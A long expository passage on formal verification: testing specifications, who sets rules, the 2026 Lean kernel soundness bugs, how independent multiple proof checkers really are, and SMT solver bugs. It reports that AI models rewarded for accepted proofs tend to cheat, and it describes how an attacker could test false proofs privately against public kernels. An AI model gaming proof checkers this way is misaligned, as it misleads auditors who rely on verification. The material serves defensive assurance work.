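The Singapore team proposes a *verification harness* instead. It treats the input bytes as instructions: each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and an argument. A theorem about all inputs then becomes a theorem about all sequences of calls. The harness has to leave out illegal sequences, such as reading from a closed handle, because a crash there would be the caller's fault. An AI agent collects the rules from the library's code and documentation and writes those about order in linear temporal logic, a language for statements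 about sequences of events. The rule that a program may read only from an open handle becomes

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

G means "always", X means "from the next step", and "¬read W open" means that no read happens until an open does, even if an open never happens. So no read can happen before the first open, or between a close and the next open.

Proving such a harness safe is harder, because the prover needs a fact that stays true after every legal call. In the example, that fact is pos ≤ cap. The faulty function violates it on the second read, which leaves pos at 80 and cap at 64. The team built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs. On average, these harnesses call 89.3 per cent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the fuzz harnesses. The team released them as challenges for others to prove. It also found new bugs by running them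 as tests, without proving them.

The example harness in *Pre-QED* also shows how easily this new kind of specification goes wrong. The stated rule is that a read may not exceed the size of the buffer, which is 64 bytes. But the harness computes each length as a remainder after division by 64, so no read is longer than 63 bytes. The theorem therefore omits the full-buffer read, which was the only one the old harness made. The harness also keeps at most one handle open at a time, although the paper elsewhere counts several open handles as legal use. Because of these two gaps, a proof about "every well-behaved client" would not cover all such clients.

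The critique applies mainly to what a buyer might infer from the word "verified", and less to the announced result, which covered only specified entry points. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to drop the phrase "formally verified software" and state which properties of which system they verified. That would take no extra work, and a reader of the handle proof would have known to ask about the second read.

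### Testing the formula

Only a person reading the theorem can directly compare the formula with what somebody wants, and this is slow. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to formalise a paper in Lean. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs, and that most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until an auditor could read them. Size also limits what people can review. The Singapore team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each exposes more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that covered them.

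A reader can also approve a formula because it looks familiar. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case where researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. Although it had little to do with Etcd, it passed every check, and an expert on Raft would probably have approved it.

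**Running the postcondition.** Trying a contract on right and wrong outputs, as Agarwal and colleagues did, takes less skill. A person who cannot read logic can still see that a contract should not accept [9] when the only lists to choose from are [1, 2] and [3]. The method finds only the mistakes that somebody thought to try, so using inputs from rival programmers was a good idea. It also works only on formulas that a computer can evaluate, and a claim about all numbers, for example, cannot be run as written.

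An auditor can test a specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. Suppose somebody raises the limit in the payment gate's code from £1,000 to £10,000. The gate now pays an unapproved invoice for £5,000, which violates the formula, so the proof fails, as it should. Now suppose somebody changes the gate to hold every payment. The proof still succeeds, because the formula only forbids certain payments. The company would want a second clause requiring that approved payments go through.

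The same test would have exposed the gap in the handle proof. Replacing the remaining bytes with the total length in a correct library introduces the bug from the example, but the theorem about the fuzz harness still holds. A failed proof doesn't establish that the changed code violates the formula, because the prover may have stopped before finding a proof. The auditor therefore needs a concrete input that violates the formula. The test also misses mistakes that the code and formula share, such as reading pence as pounds.

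**Satisfying the assumptions.** An auditor can test whether assumptions contradict each other by looking for one example that meets all of them. Kimina's statement about 3ˣ = 5 fails this test at once. The auditor should apply the same test to any condition to the left of an arrow, for instance by looking for a payment above £1,000 that the gate pays. An approved invoice for £1,500 is an example for the real gate, but there is none for the gate that holds everything, so the proof is vacuous. Finding an example shows that the assumptions are consistent and very little else. The list [1, 2, 3], for instance, meets the precondition that wrongly required a strictly increasing list.

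**Proving consequences.** An auditor can check a specification φ by trying to prove φ → ψ, where ψ is a statement that ought to follow if φ is right. In 2009 the developers of seL4 had proved only that the kernel's C code matched its specification. They later proved that the specification itself implies security properties. According to the current account of seL4, an application cannot, without authorisation, change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

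An attempted proof can be useful even when it fails. The developers of the Monad blockchain tried to prove that their rules on account balances would always leave accounts able to cover their fees, when they had a design document but no code. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that this exposed a flaw in the design within a few weeks. For the payment gate, a natural ψ is that no more than £1,000 leaves the account in a day without approval. The proof fails because two payments of £900 can go through on the same day without approval. Only this method, of those described here, can find the splitting problem mechanically, but somebody still has to think of ψ.

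One way to check a specification is to have two teams write it separately and try to prove their versions equivalent. If one team wrote the limit in Amazon's refund rule as "at most 500" and the other wrote "below 500", a solver would return 500 as the value on which they disagree. A company has no existing second version of its payment rule to compare against, but mathematics often does. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that after a group of Claude agents proved the theorem in Lean, a program confirmed that their statement of it matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's community library.

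The weakness of this method is *common-mode failure*, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate checks. Suppose each team misreads 10 per cent of the rules it formalises. If the errors are independent, both teams are wrong on 1 per cent of rules, and their wrong versions will usually differ. If half of each team's errors come from ambiguous wording that misleads both in the same way, they agree on a wrong formula for about 5 per cent of rules. Two teams that use the same AI model for the translation may do worse.

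### Who is competent to check

All these methods need somebody who understands both the formula and the thing it describes. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) observes that the annotations its verifier needs involve logic most software developers have never been taught. Nurses, grid engineers and payments clerks are presumably even less familiar with it.

Specialists in formal methods have the opposite problem. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove anything about it, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations must happen in a single step. A logician can formalise any answer, but choosing one requires knowing what the queue is for. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells this kind of expertise, but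 their example holds regardless. The firm's blog also describes the theft of $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, in April 2026, when every audited component on the blockchain did exactly what its specification required. Runtime Verification reports that the attack came through the operations around the blockchain, so an auditor who knew only the blockchain code would have found nothing to correct.

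AI may ease the shortage, but mostly for proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* foresees theorem proving without experts, although an expert still had to manage the work it describes. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make proofs easy to produce but thinks that reading and writing specifications will still require expertise. Meanwhile, Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. He points out that readers used to trust projects such as seL4 because they had been extensively peer reviewed and other people had built on them, but peer review will not grow to match the new volume.

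The British research funding agency ARIA has tried two remedies in a £59 million programme on mathematical assurance for AI. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, offers applicants a way to find partners, so that a security engineer can team up with a proof specialist. The programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The tools seem more promising, because they would let domain experts judge cases instead of formulas. For example, a payments clerk could object to five payments of £900 to the same supplier without knowing how to read formal notation.

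### Who may set the rule

An auditor with the right knowledge can establish that the formula matches its author's intention, but whether the author had the authority to decide is a separate question. The payment rule concerns the company's own money, so nobody else has much claim to a say. But suppose a verified controller selects which districts lose power when a grid runs short. One specification might require it to minimise the total energy not supplied, and another might require that no household go without power for more than two hours. A controller could be proved to meet either specification, but the choice between them affects who loses power.

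In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million through its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) to between two and six teams from law, economics and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months. ARIA sought ways for representative groups to deliberate over safety specifications and acceptable risk, and mathematical bargaining methods to settle differences that deliberation cannot resolve.

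It also sought ways to find out a society's *risk curve*, which relates the size of accidents to how often people will tolerate them. Let F(N) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A simple limit has the form

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

With a = 1, accidents that kill a hundred or more people must be a hundred times rarer than accidents that kill at least one, and with a = 2, ten thousand times rarer. Engineers can estimate F for a given plant, but they cannot work out from their training what C and a should be.

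A vote does not always settle such questions either. Three departments might have to choose between rules for the payment gate: approval above £1,000 (A), approval for every new supplier (B), or a daily cap (C). Finance prefers them in the order A, B, C, sales in the order B, C, A, and purchasing in the order C, A, B. Two of the three departments prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so if they vote on two rules at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

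*Safeguarded AI* lists six teams that ARIA funded. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads work on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on combining people's safety preferences. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on formal models of society. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies how AI research organisations should govern themselves. A group from Birmingham and the CISPA security centre in Germany studies how to verify safety without exposing private information. The list gives project titles but no results. The projects would have finished around autumn 2026 on the call's timetable, yet in May Ammann still counted gathering and combining preferences among the programme's open challenges.

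By then the programme had changed course. In November 2025 its director at the time, David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning. General AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. The May 2026 thesis moved the £18 million set aside for that team into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped the aim of building early international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified gatekeepers, on the grounds that such agreement had become less likely. The work on legitimacy stayed in the plan. ARIA had expected to open a further £1 million call on these systems' effects on society around late 2026, but in early December it listed no such call. It did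 list a call for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then attack that software.

The argument for public deliberation is strongest when a specification determines who bears harm. People who live near a plant have a claim to a say in *C* and *a*, regardless of what they know about reactors. They may also know of harms that the drafters missed. Ammann's goal is for specifications to come close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection".

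A citizens' panel, however, would probably not think to ask whether a program may read a handle twice. The Singapore team's workflow extracted 234 rules about the order of calls for just 29 libraries, and no public process could consider each of them. Doing so would also achieve little, since practically nobody wants software to leak memory. A panel also reaches its conclusions in ordinary language, so an expert or an AI model has to translate them and may make mistakes. And because a panel disbands, its members don't risk losing a licence or a job over bad drafting, as an expert does. O'Keefe's subject suggests a compromise, which is to take the rules from existing law, since a legislature has already approved them. But laws are full of words like "reasonable", and anyone who turns such a word into a number is again deciding what the rule should be.

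Even if the public chooses the goals and the level of risk and experts write the formulas, the experts' technical choices also affect who bears the risk. An engineer who models a hospital as an ordinary customer to keep the grid proof manageable is also making a decision about the risk to patients. The panel would therefore need to see what the finished formula permits, case by case, including when the hospital is running on its generator, and be able to send it back. ARIA's auditing tools could make that practical, but the programme's initial focus is cybersecurity, where the public has much less to disagree about than it would over a power cut.

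## Proof kernels: how they are trusted, how they failed and who checks them

Once people have settled on a formula, someone still has to check its proof. Proofs like those in OSS-Verify are far too long to check by hand, so a program does it. Designers of proof assistants try to build them so that only a small part of the program, the kernel, has to be correct.

### Confining trust to a kernel

A proof usually begins as a script of *tactics*, commands that search for the next few steps. Other software turns the script into a *proof term*, a full record of the argument in a very simple formal language. The kernel checks the term and accepts it only if every step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

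In Lean and Rocq, the kernel's rules are typing rules. A statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel checks this proof much as a compiler checks that a function expecting a number doesn't receive a piece of text.

Bugs in tactics don't endanger the result, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof term a tactic produces. Automated solvers such as Z3 mostly lack a separate kernel to check their results. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a kernel of about 400 lines, which a specialist can read in a day. Lean's kernel is much larger, partly because it has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, and several of the bugs described below were in those rules.

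Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. If ten rules could apply at each step of a twenty-step proof, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences to search but only twenty steps to check. According to Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers for Lean, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes on one processor to check all of Mathlib, which hundreds of people built over many years. Checking can still be slow when one short step stands for a long calculation, and since August 2026 Lean's kernel has had a default limit of 128 MB on the size of any number it computes.

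Proof assistants include a statement called False, which is supposed to have no proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of False, it will accept a proof of anything. To see why a contradiction has this effect, suppose somebody has proved both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and not-P rules out P, so Q follows. Q could be the claim that the payment gate never pays more than £1,000 without approval, and it would be provable even if the gate had no such limit. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to get the kernel to accept a proof of False.

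A bug in a proof kernel rarely makes existing proofs wrong. Most of them never use the faulty rule, and their owners can recheck them with the repaired kernel. The danger is mainly to people who accept proofs from someone with a reason to cheat, or from an AI model trained with a reward for each proof the kernel accepted.

### Who reads the proof?

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs about programs could never earn the confidence that mathematicians have in theorems. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in other work, where a mistake would eventually show. Proofs about programs do not get this scrutiny, they argued, because they are so long and dull that nobody wants to read them.

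The usual argument for relying on a proof checker is that people need to read only the statement and the kernel, and that because one kernel checks every proof, experts' scrutiny of it benefits every user. This seems right about the individual steps, which a machine checks more reliably than a tired mathematician. But it assumes that experts examine the kernel closely enough, and in 2026 AI models made it possible to test that assumption.

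### The bugs of 2026

In March the computer scientist Tristan Stérin reported an attempt to derive False in several proof checkers. He obtained seven proofs of False in Rocq, three in alternative Lean kernels and none in Lean's official kernel. The totals can't be used to rank the systems, because he reports that experts' tips on where to look were not equal across them.

On 16 March Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a further protection in a blog post, *Who Watches the Provers*. Lean can export a proof as a file, which several separately written kernels can check. He argued that an attacker would need the same bug in every kernel.

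The official kernel had a clean record until July. On 22 July its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug mattered little because an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fake a result in cruder ways.

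#### The false disproof of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

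De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean lets users define data types in terms of themselves, such as a tree made of a node and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary type. If the container (here, the list) had a parameter that none of its contents used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a nonsensical expression there and then derive False.

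Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel ignored, but its old version did not check the name of a record's type when an expression extracted a field from the record. The proof put an expression with a wrong type name in that place, so both kernels accepted it.

The bug in Bailey's kernel had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in the official kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps if users keep both up to date. This is a weaker claim than he made in March, since the attack did not need the same bug in both kernels.

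Human readers caught what both kernels missed. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug playfully to publicise his company, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the cheat to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. De Millo and colleagues could fairly credit a social process, but it worked because a disproof of Collatz attracts experts at once, which a proof about an invoicing program probably would not.

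#### August and September

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists further fixes. Together with *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on 21 August, it brings the total of confirmed soundness bugs in the kernel to six in a month. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one of the August bugs with the company's internal models and reported it. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits him with two more, one of them in the runtime that executes Lean programs.

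In one case, the fault was in a cache in Lean's kernel. Kernels constantly check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Lean's check never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. It could therefore accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal and treated everything in a group as equal. Whether it accepted a = c then depended on which checks it had run before. An attacker could use this to build a definition whose stated type disagreed with its behaviour, and derive False from the mismatch.

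Another bug affected proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. The rule is safe only if nobody can extract data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and since the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. When the kernel's test for whether an expression belonged to a statement got stuck, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, so the kernel skipped the check that prevents data extraction.

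Nanoda also accepted the bad proof, although Bailey had written that kernel separately from the official one. Lean's developers believe that the bug did not affect Lean4lean, a third kernel, even though it is a port of the official one. In July, a different bug had affected Lean4lean but not nanoda.

| Bug in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Not affected, though the Collatz proof used a different bug in its old version | Affected |
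| Order-dependent cache (August) | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Proof irrelevance (August) | Accepted the bad proof | Believed unaffected |

So a shared origin is only a rough guide to whether two kernels will fail together.

Discussing the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The August cache bug is at least a partial counterexample, because nanoda rejected both exploits. But the exploits came from OpenAI's testing, so they do not show a second kernel stopping a false proof that anyone was relying on.

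### What a second checker is worth

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a faulty proof with probability p = 0.001. If their errors are independent, both fail with probability p² = 0.000001, or one in a million. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.1 this comes to 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about one in ten thousand, which is about a hundred times the rate if the checkers failed independently. Once the first checker has failed, the second fails about one time in ten instead of one in a thousand. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint failure rate, and nobody could measure a correlation that small on a handful of kernels.

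Software engineers have long known that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities independently wrote programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

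Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, including six that never failed. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of them. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes a difference when a computer rounds the numbers. Some inputs were hard, and programmers made different mistakes on them.

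Knight and Leveson rejected the practice of multiplying failure rates as if the versions were independent, but they did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Their objection applies to kernels, which all have to implement the same awkward rules about nested data and proof irrelevance.

#### When somebody is looking for the bad proof

The calculation above also assumes that faulty proofs arise by chance. A failure rate of 0.001 means a checker accepts one in a thousand of some population of faulty proofs. An attacker who wants a false theorem accepted can download both kernels, try candidates in private and submit only one that both accept. At a joint failure rate of one in a million, blind guessing at one attempt per second would succeed after about twelve days on average. An attacker who reads the source code should need far fewer attempts.

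An attacker's work also adds up across kernels, whereas the reliability calculation multiplied their failure rates. If it takes 50 hours to find a usable hole in one kernel and 50 hours to find one in another, attacking both takes about 100 hours plus the work of combining the two exploits. Combining them may be impossible, since each kernel has to accept the whole file, including the part that exploits the other. A second kernel protects against an attacker mainly through this difficulty, which can't be estimated from failure rates on ordinary proofs. An auditor could make the attack harder by keeping one kernel private, because the attacker then could not test against it.

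*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether such an attack would also deceive people. The bet is between Max, a formal methods researcher, and Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes the recommended checks but is found to be flawed after at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined it and at least 48 hours have passed. The flaw may be in the statement or in Lean.

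Max argues that AI companies train models by rewarding accepted proofs, and that models trained this way tend to cheat. Thomas also expects cheating but thinks it leaves traces. For example, if somebody writes the bad Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas's argument is convincing for proofs that experts investigate, but less reassuring about the thousands that no expert will open.

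### More kernels

Lean's developers responded to the summer's bugs by adding more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced in October that Lean 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels, and that one command runs a proof through all of them. The extra checks take little time; con-leche, one of the new kernels, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

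Before the summer's bugs, *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already argued that Lean needed external checkers again to restore confidence in its soundness. It conceded that Lean is not the best language for writing a truly independent kernel.

Lean Kernel Arena now lists 36 entries, some of them different versions of one program. Its suite has 97 invalid proofs that a kernel must reject and 150 valid ones that it must accept. A kernel may decline a test it cannot handle, and accepting an invalid proof counts as the worst fault in the ranking. The official kernel passes every test, as expected when developers turn bugs they have fixed into tests. Nine entries accept at least one invalid proof. The failures cluster here too, since six of the nine, written in five programming languages, accept the same invalid proof. However, two pairs among the six each look like variants of one program.

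The checkers listed in Lean Kernel Arena are less independent than their number suggests. *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, while *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch. *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean probably shares some bugs with the official code and is "not really an independent implementation". Kernels can also share a component, such as a library for large numbers. Lean uses GMP, and older versions of GMP had bugs that could lead to unsound results.

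The Arena also exposed a problem that earlier sections described for specifications. Joachim Breitner, who set it up, wrote in *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) that it was unclear what an external checker should do. No agreed document covers every case, so he asked whether the standard was whatever the official kernel does, oddities included. In January, for example, nanoda accepted "theorems" that did not state a proposition. This could not be used to prove False, but the official kernel rejected them, so Bailey changed nanoda to match. Developers who settle such questions by copying the official kernel may also copy its mistakes. The suite now includes 30 corner cases that have no expected answer.

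### Comparing the statement with the proof

A kernel confirms that a file contains a valid proof of something. It does not confirm that this is the theorem the auditor asked about. Lean makes this easy to get wrong, because a file can redefine notation or even the command that declares a theorem. A tool called *comparator* deals with this. Its developer, Henrik Böving, explained the design in *FRO's new verifier* (2025), a discussion that Jason Rute started. Applied to the payment gate, it would work like this:

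1. The company writes a challenge file that contains the gate, the formula and no proof. Comparator trusts this file completely.
2. The supplier sends a solution file with the proof. Comparator assumes that it may be malicious and compiles it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot alter the rest of the computer.
3. A separate process exports the result as a plain data file, which cannot run any code.
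4. Comparator checks that the proof uses only axioms on the company's list.
5. It checks that the theorem, and every definition that the theorem depends on, is identical in the two files.
6. It runs the kernel on the exported proof, and can run other kernels on the same file.

Steps 4 to 6 took only 176 lines of code when Böving described them. The comparison would catch a supplier who had quietly redefined "approved" to include every payment. It does not protect against a bug in the kernel itself, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the July bug got through.

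The tool also depends entirely on the challenge file. Böving warned against generating that file automatically from an AI's solution, since a mistake in the solution's statement would then appear in both files and the comparison would succeed. Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes and many proofs to arrive without a challenge. The company therefore needs someone who can write or at least read the formula, and the previous section described the shortage of such people.

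### Kernels with proofs of their own

If testing cannot rule out further bugs, a natural step is to prove the kernel correct. Several projects do this, and their proofs differ in how much they cover.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a formal account of Rocq's logic written in Rocq, with a type checker that its developers proved correct for a large part of the language. That part excludes some features, including the module system. Lean4Lean combines Mario Carneiro's formalisation of Lean's logic with an unfinished proof that the Lean4Lean kernel follows it. The proof of consistency did not yet cover self-referential data types when the Collatz bug appeared, and Lean4Lean had that bug. De Moura expects that trying to finish that part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

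Candle is a version of HOL Light whose developers, including Kumar, proved it correct down to the machine code. Such a proof is easier for HOL Light than for Lean because HOL Light has a simpler logic and a smaller kernel.

The new con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner, and the official kernel checked the proof. It shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so a proof of False could get through only if set theory were inconsistent or something outside the proof went wrong. The proof does not cover the compiler or Lean's runtime, where Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) found a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche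 into con-ron, a Rust version that relies on a different compiler, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm.

The con-leche proof seems circular, because a faulty official kernel might have accepted a faulty proof about its replacement. Anyone can reduce this risk by checking the proof with other kernels. The Arena's valid tests include an export of con-leche, presumably with its proof, and most of the complete kernels accept the export. Con-leche accepts it too, but that adds little assurance, since a bad kernel could accept a bad proof about itself.

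#### The limit that Gödel found

Part of the circularity cannot be removed. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence even if it existed, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including its own consistency.

Every verified kernel therefore assumes something that its own logic cannot prove. MetaRocq assumes that computation in Rocq's logic always terminates, and Con-leche assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Logicians know how strong the assumption has to be for Lean. Its logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on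 Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpens this result by showing that Lean and this extended ZFC prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

With payments and lists coded as numbers, the gate's formula is a statement of this kind. Someone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic about the gate. Most set theorists consider these cardinals safe, and an auditor of a payment system has far more pressing worries. De Moura attributes the Collatz bug to the implementation, and the August fixes also changed the code but not the logic. A verified kernel helps with implementation bugs, since Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving that a program implements a logic correctly.

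Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. He works in a tradition that goes back to Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s, in which the programming language protects the kernel. "Theorem" is a data type, and only the rules of inference can create a theorem. The system does not need to store proof terms, which take up a lot of memory. Developers also derive complicated features, such as self-referential data types, from a few simple axioms instead of adding rules for them to the kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

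The approach would have avoided the Collatz bug, which was in the kernel's special rules for nested types, because the kernel would have had no such rules. But without a stored proof, outside auditors have to rerun the supplier's scripts in the same proof assistant, unless somebody has added a way to export proofs. A certificate lets them use their own checker, even one written years later. For a company that buys proofs from strangers, storing certificates seems worth the extra memory.

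### Who maintains the kernels

Most of the Lean work involves one nonprofit, the Lean FRO, which maintains the official kernel and developed comparator. It also employs Breitner, who set up the Arena and supervised con-leche. De Moura is its chief architect and also a senior scientist at AWS, according to his talk *The State of Lean* (2026). AWS has its own interest in Lean because it used Lean to model Cedar, the policy language behind its commercial gate for AI agents. Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013 (Broekhoff, 2025). Ten years later, philanthropies including the Simons and Sloan foundations funded the FRO's launch.

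Four kernels now come with Lean. The FRO developed two of them, con-leche and con-ron. Carneiro and other community members wrote lean4lean, but they derived it from the official code. Nanoda is the only one that an outsider wrote independently, and it depends heavily on Bailey. The proofs behind con-leche and con-ron give a kind of assurance that separate authorship cannot, but an auditor who wants a check by someone other than the builder has few choices.

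The alternatives to Lean rely more on public research. Rocq is based mainly at Inria, a French state institute, and its developers keep a public list of its critical bugs. Universities in Cambridge and Munich developed Isabelle, and academics built Candle, which Kumar's company now uses.

None of these groups can easily match the AI companies at finding bugs. Selsam's reports came from models that OpenAI had not released, and maintainers learned of the faults because OpenAI chose to tell them. Max and Thomas ask funders to pay the people who develop and verify kernels, for Lean and its rivals. They also want soundness bugs listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities, so that a company still running an old kernel would be more likely to hear about them.

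## Automated solvers and neural network verifiers

No proof kernel checked the proofs about PocketFlow or the AI-written contracts in the Dafny and Verus studies. Dafny and Verus depend on an automated solver, a program that checks whether any values make a formula true. Most neural network verifiers also work without a kernel. In both cases, the evidence that a system is safe is usually one word of output from a large, heavily optimised program.

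### From a program to a yes or no

In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson explains how Dafny, F* and similar tools work. A programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and other assertions. The tool turns the code and annotations into *verification conditions*, formulas that, if true, guarantee that the program meets its contract, and sends them to an SMT solver such as Z3. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", meaning the formulas can be about numbers, lists or text.) Verus works the same way, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) notes that Verus's results are sound only if its trusted computing base is correct.

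For the payment gate, let a be the amount, s whether the payment is on the approved list, and r whether the gate pays. The tool negates the specification and asks whether any values satisfy both of these lines:

```
r ↔ (a ≤ 1000 ∨ s)        what the program does
r ∧ a > 1000 ∧ ¬s         a violation of the rule
```

If the gate pays, the first line requires a small amount or a listed payment, and the second line excludes both. The solver returns "unsat", meaning that no such values exist, and Dafny reports success. For the earlier variant of the gate with a £10,000 limit, the solver would return "sat" with a violating payment, such as £5,000 without approval.

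When a solver answers "sat", anyone can check the answer by putting the payment it found through the gate. An "unsat" answer is a claim about every possible value, and solvers normally give no evidence for it. If the claim is wrong, a faulty program counts as verified.

A solver can also give a correct answer about the wrong formula. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, show how their tool translates the C expression x + 42, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. C does not define the result if the sum overflows, so the tool produces one formula for the sum and another requiring x to be small enough. The largest such integer is 2³¹ − 1, so the condition should be x < 2³¹ − 42, but the article gives x < 2³¹ − 32. The slip may well be only in the article, but a verifier that used this condition would accept ten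 values of x for which the sum overflows, and the solver would not detect the error.

Released tools have had bugs of this kind. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces several to the translation step. For example, VerCors translated two integer types of different sizes into a single type, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, failed to reflect updates to certain shared variables in the formulas. Anyone who relies on such a verifier therefore has to trust both the translator and the solver.

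### What testing has found in solvers

Testers rarely know the right answer to a randomly generated formula, so they give it to two solvers. If one returns "sat" and the other "unsat", they substitute the values supplied with the "sat" answer into the formula. If the formula is true for those values, the "unsat" answer was wrong.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 in four months, including 29 soundness bugs. The Yin-Yang project, which grew out of this work, now lists 1,199 bugs in Z3, including 386 soundness bugs, and 465 in CVC4 and its successor cvc5, including 77 soundness bugs. About two-fifths of the Z3 bugs appear only with non-default settings. The soundness counts also overstate the danger to program verification, because they usually include wrong "sat" answers, which would give a Dafny user a false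 alarm instead of a false proof.

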